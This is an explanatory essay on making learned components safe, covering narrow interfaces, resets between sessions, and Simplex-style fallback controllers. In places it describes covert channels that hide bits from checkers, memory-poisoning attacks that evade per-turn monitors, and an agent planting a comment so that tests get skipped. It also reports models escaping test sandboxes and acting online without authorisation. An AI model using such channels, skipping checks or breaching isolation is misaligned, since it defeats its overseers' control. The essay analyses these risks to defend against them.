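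Suppose the arm's network sends messages with three fields: the type of box, its position on the pallet and the speed of the motion. If each field has eight possible values, there are 8³ = 512 possible messages, and each carries log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the network instead sends 2,000 characters of text, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the message can carry 2,000 × log₂ 95, or about 13,100 bits, nearly 1,500 times as much. An engineer can list all 512 messages and delete the bad ones in advance, such as the eight that combine the heaviest box with the highest speed. No one could list all the possible texts, because the number of them has almost 4,000 digits.

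A narrow input keeps out irrelevant context. The commenter would remove the date and time from a model's inputs and withhold passengers' identities from an air traffic control system. If the network never receives these facts, testers do not have to check how it would respond to them. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposes fixed interfaces that express tasks and results in the notation of one field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. He grants that it is sometimes hard to judge how much a system can infer from what remains. For instance, a system could guess the month from an order for Christmas decorations, even without a date.

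Injected instructions cannot pass through a narrow channel either. If somebody writes an instruction on a box and the network reads it, a text field can carry the sentence to the next component, which may obey it. A field with eight box types has no room for a sentence. Whoever wrote on the box may still trick the network into reporting the wrong type, but this produces a false value in a known field, which the wrapper can treat with suspicion. (Some designs for language-model agents separate trusted instructions from untrusted data for the same reason.)

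A network can hide a message in its output without making errors only if more than one output is acceptable. A text with 50 places where either of two words would do can carry a 50-bit message and still read normally. If each field in the arm's schema has exactly one correct value, any hidden message makes at least one field wrong, and a checker can find the error. If four pallet positions are equally good, the network can hide two bits in its choice of position.

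Small messages can also add up. At ten messages a second, a 9-bit channel carries as much as the full text field in about two and a half minutes. A message's timing can carry information too. If a component can choose among 16 moments to send a message, it gains another four bits. Designers can fix the times at which messages are sent and limit how many a session contains, but this helps less if the component keeps a memory between sessions.

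### What narrow interfaces cost

The arm's schema cannot describe a ninth type of box, or record that a box has a torn corner and needs support from below. Either the designers add fields, which widens the channel, or someone has to handle such boxes separately.

Some inputs cannot be narrow. A one-megapixel colour image, for example, contains about 24 million bits. The commenter would replace the image with a map of the space around the robot and a list of the objects in it. Another component then has to turn the image into the list, and that component will usually be learned and have a wide input too. The benefit is that its mistakes reach the rest of the system only as wrong entries in the list.

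*Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) proposes a design that takes this to an extreme. A camera feeds several small neural networks, each of which classifies one thing, such as the type of object in view. Each network sends only the number of its most probable class, as an 8-bit integer, to a separate circuit that selects an action. (Eight bits allow 256 values, too few for the 500 object types in Sudhakar's own example.) Because the message doesn't include confidence, it is the same whether the network gives that class a probability of 51% or 99%. Sudhakar suggests a wider link that includes the probabilities, or an extra "uncertain" value that leads to a safe action. Adding an eight-level confidence field to the arm's schema would take only three more bits, although it would multiply the number of possible messages by eight.

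Separation can also make a machine less safe. An aircraft's thrust and its pitch, the angle of its nose, affect each other. In the aircraft Rushby describes, the autothrottle managed thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, with no higher-level function to coordinate them. Each kept interfering with the other, especially in turbulence. Designers compensated by adding control modes, and Rushby argues that these contributed to pilots' confusion about what the automation was doing, a type of problem implicated in numerous fatal crashes. So designers should usually put functions that depend closely on each other inside one boundary.

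### What a bounded command set guarantees

Sudhakar's circuit contains a table that assigns one action from a fixed set O to every combination of answers. Combinations the designers did not list lead to a safe action, such as doing nothing or calling a person. The circuit can therefore never issue a command outside O, even if an attacker controls the networks completely. The proof assumes that the circuit, the link to it and the actuators' electronics all work correctly. Sudhakar has not built a prototype or analysed how these parts might fail.

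The guarantee does not ensure that the system chooses the right command. One of Sudhakar's examples is a factory inspection system that can pass a part, reject it, call a person or stop the line. If the networks mistake a cracked part for a sound one, the circuit works as designed and passes the cracked part. A medical version can administer drug A or drug B, alert a physician, escalate or do nothing, so it could give A to a patient who needs B and still be within the permitted set of commands.

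A limit on single commands does not limit sequences of them. Twenty doses of drug A in an hour may be fatal even if one dose is harmless. Five commands over 20 steps give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences, so the designers need a separate rule, such as a counter that blocks the drug after the permitted dose. A bounded command set removes dangerous proposals outside the set from q in the accident bound q·s + u·d + h·f. Wrong choices within the set still count towards q, and only the wrapper's other checks can stop them.

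### Isolation, secrecy and permissions

Isolation in the ISO sense concerns whether failures can spread, so it does not require secrecy. AUTOSAR's guidance on memory protection treats it as necessary to stop a program from writing to another program's working memory, but optional to stop it from reading that memory, since reading does not corrupt anything. Rushby similarly notes that when a partition restarts, some processor registers may still contain values from the previous partition. This is acceptable in avionics if the software works correctly regardless of those values, but computer security experts would object because the leftover values leak information.

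A learned component needs the stricter rule on reading because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may use anything it can open, while conventional software uses a stray value only if an instruction refers to it. The second premise therefore covers what a component can receive as well as what it can affect.

Restricting an agent's permissions limits how it may use a channel, while isolating the agent removes the channel altogether. An agent that may send email to only one address still has a working connection to a mail server, and the restriction holds only as long as the software that checks the address keeps working.

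### How isolation held up in 2026

General-purpose agents usually run tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that should connect to the outside only through routes its designers chose. In 2026, two leading developers found that such environments had not been isolated.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models gained internet access they should not have had during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include stronger network protections, confined execution, regular automated security testing and closer monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models reached real computer systems from a misconfigured third-party test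 environment that should have been offline. Anthropic's response includes changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic's post also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. This was not a failure of isolation, because the testers had opened the channel that the model used.

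Both developers had reduced the models' usual safeguards for these evaluations, so the incidents say little about how often isolation fails in ordinary use. They do show that engineers cannot leave such failures out of the accident bound. Let i be the probability that isolation fails in a session, and count every failure as an accident. The bound becomes

q·s + u·d + h·f + i

If i is one in a thousand, the bound cannot fall below one in a thousand, however good the wrapper and the fallback controller are.

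Ordinary test sessions give weak evidence about i, because a misconfiguration persists from one session to the next until someone finds it. Even a thousand sessions in which no model used a gap do not show that there is none. Direct attempts to find gaps, such as the security testing that OpenAI plans, give better evidence. Developers also cannot rely on knowing in advance which models will exploit a gap. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment of this severity, and it has since added tests for such behaviour.

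## Resetting the component between tasks

A narrow interface limits what a component can pass on in one session, but a component with a memory can collect small amounts of information over many sessions. Its thousandth session may differ from its first in ways that nobody tested. The argument's third premise is that nothing carries over between sessions. Under that premise, the error rate measured in tests also applies in service.

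### Three meanings of stateless

People call a system "stateless" when its weights are frozen, when its working memory is erased, or when a transaction leaves the whole service as it was before. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Frozen weights are the numbers produced by training, kept unchanged while the network is in service. If a developer retrains the network every night on the day's logs, the weights are not frozen, and yesterday's test results come from a network that has since been replaced.

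Working memory is whatever the network has read or computed since the session began, such as recent camera images or a half-finished plan. The robot arm's wrapper erases it after every pallet.

The LessWrong commenter who proposed stateless AI services defines a transaction as a run that leaves the service's software in the same state as at the start. That software includes the databases, caches and message queues around the network, as well as the network itself. In the commenter's example, the wrapper might clear a bricklaying robot's state as soon as the robot finishes one separable wall and has to move to the next.

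A chat assistant that keeps notes on its users can retain information between conversations even though its model does not. The model's weights are frozen and each conversation starts with an empty working memory, but the program around the model then copies the notes into that memory.

Resetting the component does not undo its physical work. If the bricklaying robot builds a wall two centimetres out of line, it will start the adjoining wall from a misaligned corner even if its memory has been cleared. The commenter's condition that the wall be separable is important because it puts the reset at a point where the physical work also starts afresh.

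### Why a tested error rate might carry over

The commenter argues for resets by saying that the network is as likely to be right in service as it was in the tests if its weights are frozen, the simulation is realistic, and the real inputs resemble those of the training simulator.

Let e(x) be the probability that the network errs on input x. Frozen weights and a blank start make e the same function in every session. The tested error rate is the average of e over the simulator's inputs, and the error rate in service is its average over the real ones. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any set of inputs. Since e is never more than 1,

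error rate in service ≤ tested error rate + δ

If δ is zero, the tested rate carries over exactly. If the tests show one error in a thousand and δ is 1%, the bound is 1.1%, almost all of it due to the simulator's inaccuracy. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the network always fails on the inputs the simulator produces too rarely. But a claim of one error in 10,000 still needs either a simulator of about that accuracy or other evidence about those inputs.

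The formula also assumes that the simulator marks every action that would be an error in reality as an error. If the simulated cardboard has too much friction, the network can pass the test with a grip that drops real boxes. The commenter would check for this by running a copy of the simulator alongside each robot and comparing its predictions with what happens. This should work for common situations, but rare ones will take a long time to check.

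Even when each input is familiar, the proportions can also differ from those in the tests. Suppose 1% of the boxes in the tests have torn tape, and the network fails on 5% of those and 0.01% of the others. Its tested error rate is about 0.06%. If a new supplier raises the share of torn boxes to 20%, the error rate rises to about 1%, but a check for unfamiliar inputs should not reject any of the boxes.

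Tests may miss rare situations. A situation that arises in one of every 50,000 sessions has a 94% chance of never appearing in 3,000 tests. The 3/n bound is still correct, but a fleet of robots that runs 50,000 sessions a day will encounter the situation about once a day.

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. If one label design in a billion makes the network mistake a heavy box for a light one, testers will almost certainly miss it, but somebody who finds it can print it on every box. The relevant number is then the highest e(x) among the inputs the attacker can supply, and the average is a poor guide to it. The commenter acknowledges this problem, citing a chatbot that people tricked into selling a car for $1. Resets even help the attacker somewhat. An input that worked once will probably work again on the same weights, and a network without memory cannot detect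 repeated attempts by the same person, so the wrapper has to count them.

Frozen weights also keep copies of a network alike, so if 10,000 robot arms running it meet the same misleading label on the same morning, they may all fail together. The average error rate could be one in a thousand whether failures cluster like this or occur ten a day across the fleet.

### Whether forgetting constrains behaviour

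Another participant in the LessWrong discussion called the proposal a non sequitur, asking why a system that stores no state should obey any meaningful constraint. The objection is right that a reset does not by itself constrain behavior. If a network throws boxes when it starts with no stored state, it will throw them again after every reset.

The commenter replies that the reason for the constraint is measurement. A frozen network without memory is a fixed mathematical function, so testers can measure how often it does what they want. If it could change in service, the measurement would go out of date. The commenter adds that resets are not enough, because the scheme fails if any other element is missing, such as large and realistic tests, the input check or the narrow schema.

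Resets also limit how much errors and planted instructions can accumulate. A mistaken estimate of a box's weight, or an instruction that somebody slipped into the input, can affect the network only until the session ends.

Such a model could still betray its users, contrary to the commenter's further conclusion. A fixed function can contain a harmful response to some rare input, and freezing the weights preserves it. Resets obstruct a betrayal that the model has to prepare over several sessions, provided it cannot save notes between them. Even then, copies with the same weights might settle on the same plan without communicating.

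### Errors that lead to more errors

In most tasks with several steps, the component's own actions partly determine what it sees next, but the transfer argument treats inputs as coming from outside. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for systems that learn to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Developers usually train such a system on the situations the expert encountered. A small steering error then takes the car to a position the expert never occupied, where the system has no example to follow and is more likely to err again.

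Suppose the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step of an H-step task. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never recovers, it loses that step and all the later ones, H − t + 1 in total, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains. The expected loss is therefore at most εH(H + 1)/2, so it can grow with the square of the task's length, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. If ε is one in 10,000, the learner loses about 0.5 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 48 in a task of 1,000. A learner that recovered immediately from every error would lose only 0.01 and 0.1 steps on average.

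Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner, so that the training data include situations the learner creates. This improved performance in a kart-racing video game and *Mario Bros.* In later methods, the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that even these methods cannot do better than plain copying in the worst case, so the designers of a real machine need to know whether its mistakes can be repaired.

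By the same arithmetic, shorter sessions reduce the expected loss. If engineers divide N steps into sessions of H steps, and every session begins in a familiar situation, the expected loss is about (N/H) × εH²/2 = εNH/2, which grows in proportion to N instead of N². In the example, ten sessions of 100 steps lose about 5 steps in all, compared with 48 in one long session. This reduction depends on the familiar starting point. An empty pallet provides one for the robot arm, but erasing the network's memory halfway up a leaning stack does not, because the next box still has to go on that stack.

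### Checking each step

Small error rates add up even when one error does not cause another. A component that gets each step right with probability 99.9% completes 1,000 steps without an error only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To complete all 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, it could err only about once in 100,000 steps.

Suppose an independent checker examines each step before the next one begins, and the wrapper repeats any step that fails the check. If the checker catches 90% of the errors, about one step in 10,000 still goes wrong, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it catches 99% of the errors, that chance rises to 99%. These figures assume that the checker does not share the component's blind spots and that a failed step can be repeated. The arm can try again if it has put a box in the wrong place, but perhaps not if it has dropped the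 box.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach to an extreme with language models. The task is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, while a system with a 1% error rate per step would fail after about 100 on average. The paper's system, MAKER, divides the work into the smallest possible subtasks and discards suspicious responses. For each subtask, it collects answers until one is k votes ahead. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error.

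If the votes are independent and each is right with probability p, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, about one step in 100 million goes wrong, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps is about 99%. Each step takes roughly four answers. Real votes from the same model are not fully independent, so MAKER discards responses that look suspicious.

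The puzzle suits this method better than most office jobs would. Each move has one right answer, which a player can work out from the current arrangement of disks and the previous move, so forgetting everything else does no harm.

### State outside the component

A reset clears only what the wrapper's designers thought to clear. Suppose a coding agent starts every session with a blank memory, but in one session it writes a comment in the program that certain tests are unreliable and don't need to be run. In the next session, the agent reads the comment and skips the tests. The comment works as a memory, although nobody designed it as one. Restoring the old files would remove the comment, but also the day's work. Tool settings can also carry information between sessions, as can an email to a colleague who replies the next morning.

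*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, supplies a useful notation. Let Mₜ be what the memory contains after session t, with M₀ empty. Each session begins by retrieving some of the contents and ends by updating them:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request, cₜ is the retrieved material, and τₜ is the record of the session. The functions ρ and U represent the memory system's read and write operations. A stateless service is the special case in which Mₜ always equals M₀.

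Otherwise, the error rate in session t can depend on the memory Mₜ₋₁. The accident bound then needs a separate qₜ for each session in place of q, the probability that the component proposes something dangerous on a familiar input. Tests that begin with an empty memory measure only q₁. Testers can start some trials with full memories, much as Butler and Finelli recommended sampling each stage of a mission, but there are far more possible histories than stages.

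### What resets cost

Driving shows why engineers cannot erase everything. When a child walks behind a parked van, the next camera image does not show the child. A car that kept nothing from the earlier images would have no reason to slow down. A single image also gives little information about how fast anything is moving.

The LessWrong proposal allows each frame of input to include the objects tracked so far, with their estimated identities and velocities, and even some of the network's internal values from the previous frame. The proposed driving system therefore has memory between frames, although the wrapper can erase it at the end of a trip. The list of objects is relatively safe, because ordinary software can inspect it and delete entries that are too old. The stored internal values are harder to justify, because nobody can read them and they could carry forward almost any information.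 An error can persist in either form. If the tracker wrongly records that the child has walked away, the car will keep acting on that error until new evidence corrects it.

Resets also discard useful experience. If the arm drops a box because the batch is greasy, the same network with its memory cleared is likely to drop another from the next pallet. Somebody has to add information about the grease, through a field in the schema or a new round of training.

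The obvious drawback of resetting a software agent is that it has to reread the project. If reading takes ten minutes and the job takes eight hours of other work, a reset after each hour means eight readings instead of one, which adds 70 minutes. Resets also work badly for tasks that are hard to divide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Resets would suit a thousand one-hour mathematics problems very well, but METR does not count these as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately.

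### How long language-model agents work

General-purpose agents have moved towards longer tasks. METR's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with this task set.

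*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful.

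The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

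Succeeding half the time is a very low standard for a safety argument. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of less than a minute and a half. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Erasing the agent's memory and trying again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

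Agents do worse on actual work than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, so it and Naam disagree less than his title suggests. Both sets of figures support using short sessions with a check after each, wherever people can divide the work that way.

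### Memory corrupted by hostile text

Agents that return to the same project or user need stored notes, but hostile text can persist in those notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker writes a document, web page or code repository so that an assistant that reads it will store a false memory about the user. The memory can go unused for a time and then be retrieved in several later conversations. Assistants based on GPT-5.5 stored the false memories up to 99.8% of the time, and those based on Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. These figures measure only storage. The attack does harm only if the assistant later retrieves the memory and acts on it.

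Persistence gives the attacker many chances at those later stages. Suppose a stored memory has a 10% chance of influencing each later conversation, independently of the others. The chance that it influences at least one of the next 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the wrapper erased the memory after the first session, the chance would be zero. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* likewise inserts hostile text into a single observation in one session and does not alter the user's requests or the memory software. The agent's own memory updates then carry the text's influence into later sessions.

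Inspecting each memory as the agent writes it catches only crude attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of a note saying that a company's production service has moved to what is actually the attacker's address. A filter could recognise this as harmful. A subtler attacker can split the message among several individually plausible notes, or plant a note that seems neutral until some ordinary event makes it relevant. The harmful action then comes in a different turn from the injection, so a monitor that checks one turn at a time may flag neither.

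Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, so the features that make memory useful also make it dangerous. They also found that existing defences against injected instructions do not cover attacks through memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points to a similar gap in earlier research on controlling what agents store, which considered only whether the memories were useful.

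Designers who cannot give up memory can restrict it. They can start each session from a human-reviewed copy, delete new entries after a few sessions, or store values in fixed fields instead of free text. For the robot arm, an entry might contain only a box type and one of eight grip strengths, which is enough to record the greasy boxes. Like any narrow interface, this format keeps out instructions but not false values. The attacker's address in the *MemPoison* example would fit in an address field, so the wrapper would also have to check it against an approved list that the agent cannot change.

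## Fallback controllers and the rule for switching to them

Isolation and resets limit how far a learned component's mistake can spread, but the mistake can still cause an immediate accident. The fallback controller is meant to prevent that. The argument's fourth premise is that this controller can always take over in time. Engineers can prove this for a given machine. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions.

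### A way to replace software in a running factory

Engineers invented the Simplex architecture to make software upgrades safe, long before they worried about the safety of neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve its product. The improvement required only a minor software change, but the line manager firmly opposed it because the technician who wrote the original program had left and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process.

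Critical systems often run copies of a program on several computers and act on the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains the same error. Majority voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it whenever its output differs, so even a good upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, those two can outvote the one still running the old version.

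Their solution is analytic redundancy. Two programs are analytically redundant if both satisfy the same requirements, even when their outputs differ. An airliner's oxygen masks and pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, because either can keep the passengers alive. The computers can then vote on whether the plant is behaving acceptably. One computer controls the plant while the others monitor it. If most of them detect a violation, another computer takes over within two sampling periods, which is at most 40 milliseconds if the slowest computer samples every 20 milliseconds.

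Sha and colleagues define acceptable behaviour by dividing the plant's states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury. Operational states are those the application needs to do its work. All other states are hazardous, meaning the plant has left normal operation but has not yet harmed anything. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state, and the fallback controller has to act within it.

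In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. This was a good test against unexpected faults, although a pendulum is a very simple system and they don't say how many attempts were made.

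### Using simplicity to control complexity

In 2001 Sha turned the idea into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that bubble sort, which is slow, is correct, but cannot prove this for a faster, more complicated program. They run the fast program under a time limit, allow it only to rearrange the items, and check whether the result is in order. For 10,000 items, the check takes 9,999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take about 50 million. If the fast program is late or wrong, they run bubble sort instead. The final result is therefore always correct, and the longest possible wait is the time limit plus the time bubble sort takes.

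Control is harder because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha points out that the wrapper does not need this check. It can execute a doubtful command if the simple controller could still keep the plant stable afterwards, and reject it otherwise.

The Boeing 777 similarly has two flight controllers. The normal controller, written for that aircraft, optimises performance over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Sha counts the older control laws as simple because engineers understand them well and have little left to verify. Few learned components have a predecessor with such a record, so their designers usually have to write a new fallback.

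### The recoverable region and the safety proof

A machine can be undamaged and still be certain to crash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The recoverable region excludes such states. It is the largest set of states, R, with two properties:

- R contains no unsafe state.
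- If the fallback controller acts for one cycle from any state in R, the plant is still in R.

Let f(x, u) be the state one cycle after state x if the plant receives command u, and let β(x) be the fallback's command in state x. The second property is then that f(x, β(x)) is in R for every x in R.

The switching rule lets the learned controller act for one cycle only if every state it could reach in that cycle is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts.

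The proof is by induction. Suppose the plant is in R at the start of a cycle. The next state is also in R, by the switching rule if the learned controller acts and by the second property if the fallback acts. A plant that starts in R therefore stays there, and it never enters an unsafe state because R contains none.

The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works. The controller could be a neural network, a person or a random number generator, and engineers do not have to repeat the proof when developers replace it. But the wrapper must know the current state, the function f must describe the real plant, and the fallback must run on time. If all of this holds, two terms in the accident bound are zero. These are s, the probability that the wrapper lets a dangerous proposal through, and a different f, the probability that the fallback fails. In practice, both terms depend on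 how often the assumptions fail.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s², so the car needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to stop from speed v, or 33.3 metres from 20 m/s. The recoverable region contains every state in which the gap to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance.

The wrapper has to switch earlier, because the learned controller can make things worse during its next cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car could travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s. The fallback would then need 20.3²/12 ≈ 34.3 metres. The wrapper must therefore switch when the gap falls below about 36.4 metres. In general, for a period t, acceleration a and braking rate b, the switching distance is

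vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b)

The wrapper can wait slightly longer before switching to the fallback if it checks the command the learned controller proposes instead of the worst one it could propose. A command to hold the speed at 20 m/s is acceptable down to 35.3 metres. The basic algorithm in Hobbs and colleagues does this by simulating each proposed command for one step before it takes effect.

Delay makes a larger difference. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late and the car keeps accelerating in the meantime, t is 0.4 seconds and the switching distance rises to 45.7 metres. If the car may also be going 0.5 m/s faster than measured, and the distance sensor may read a metre too long, it rises to 48.7 metres. Making the brakes respond faster would let the learned controller keep control for longer than buying a more precise distance sensor would.

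Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies nearly the same formula to a car following another, but subtracts the distance the front car would cover while braking as hard as it can. If both cars are going 20 m/s and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², this distance is 25 metres. The minimum gap is then 11.4 metres with a response time of 0.1 seconds, or 40.6 metres with a response time of one second. Other rules cover sideways distances and right of way. The rules aim to keep the car from causing a collision, but another driver who behaves outside the assumed limits can still hit it.

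### Finding the region for more complicated machines

The car in the example has only two state variables, gap and speed, so one inequality describes its recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues describe two methods for harder cases. In the explicit method, engineers calculate a region in advance and store it. For complex machines, the calculations may be intractable, or they may find only a small part of the true region, which makes the wrapper intervene unnecessarily.

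In the implicit method, the wrapper simulates the fallback's manoeuvre while the machine runs. It accepts a state if the simulated path avoids every unsafe state and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe. A car could end by standing still in a safe place, and a fixed-wing aircraft could end by flying in a circle. Longer simulations can identify more recoverable states, but they are less accurate.

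ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, gives manufacturers a way to use this approach. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it is ASTM's first standard of its kind, and it puts most of the verification work on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. A manufacturer could therefore use a main controller too complex to certify by existing standards. The first version follows the Simplex pattern, and the second also allows designs that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

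The standard's architecture allows several fallbacks, for example separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. These can conflict when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. One existing design deals with the ground first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while it climbs. The induction proof shows why separate fallbacks are not enough. A state can be in each hazard's recoverable region even if no single command keeps the aircraft in both. An integrated controller can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it takes much more time and money to develop.

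### Auto GCAS and the cost of false alarms

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has used an implicit Simplex design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

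The system repeatedly predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. It acts when the predicted path, with a buffer added, would touch the terrain. The decision therefore does not depend on why the pilot is diving or whether the pilot is conscious. Terrain is easier to predict than traffic, however, because it does not move.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. The switching proof does not apply in any of these cases. The designers accepted these limits because pilots would otherwise have rejected the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

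Researchers in a 1995 study tested how late the system could wait by asking pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles, and to pull up when they felt they had to. They used the pilots' ratings to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system begins its recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery is not a nuisance. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily without much harm but should almost never miss a person in the way.

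They also cite a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS, which increased test pilots' trust. If this means that the fallback fails in 2% of the cases that need it, the h·f term in the accident bound is 2 in 10 million for a pilot who needs rescuing once in 100,000 flights, and 2 in 10,000 for a learned controller that needs rescuing once in 100 flights. So even with a good fallback, designers need a learned controller that rarely requires rescue.

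### Switching back, and switching too often

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. If no one is available, the simple fallback has to finish the task. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the wrapper return control to the disabled controller automatically.

If the fallback returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer applies, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. In the braking example, suppose the fallback takes over at 20 m/s with a gap of 36.35 metres. A tenth of a second later, after one cycle, the car is going 19.4 m/s and the gap is 34.38 metres. The switching distance at that speed is 34.30 metres, so the learned controller regains control. If it accelerates, the fallback takes over again a tenth of a second later. Hobbs and colleagues call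 such abrupt changes "chatter" and note that they can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

The remedy is a stricter condition for switching back. Phan and colleagues tested one on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and keeps control until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Another method is to simulate the learned controller for several steps and return control only if it would not trigger another switch. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The choice of condition affects performance more than safety, since the original switching rule still applies after control returns.

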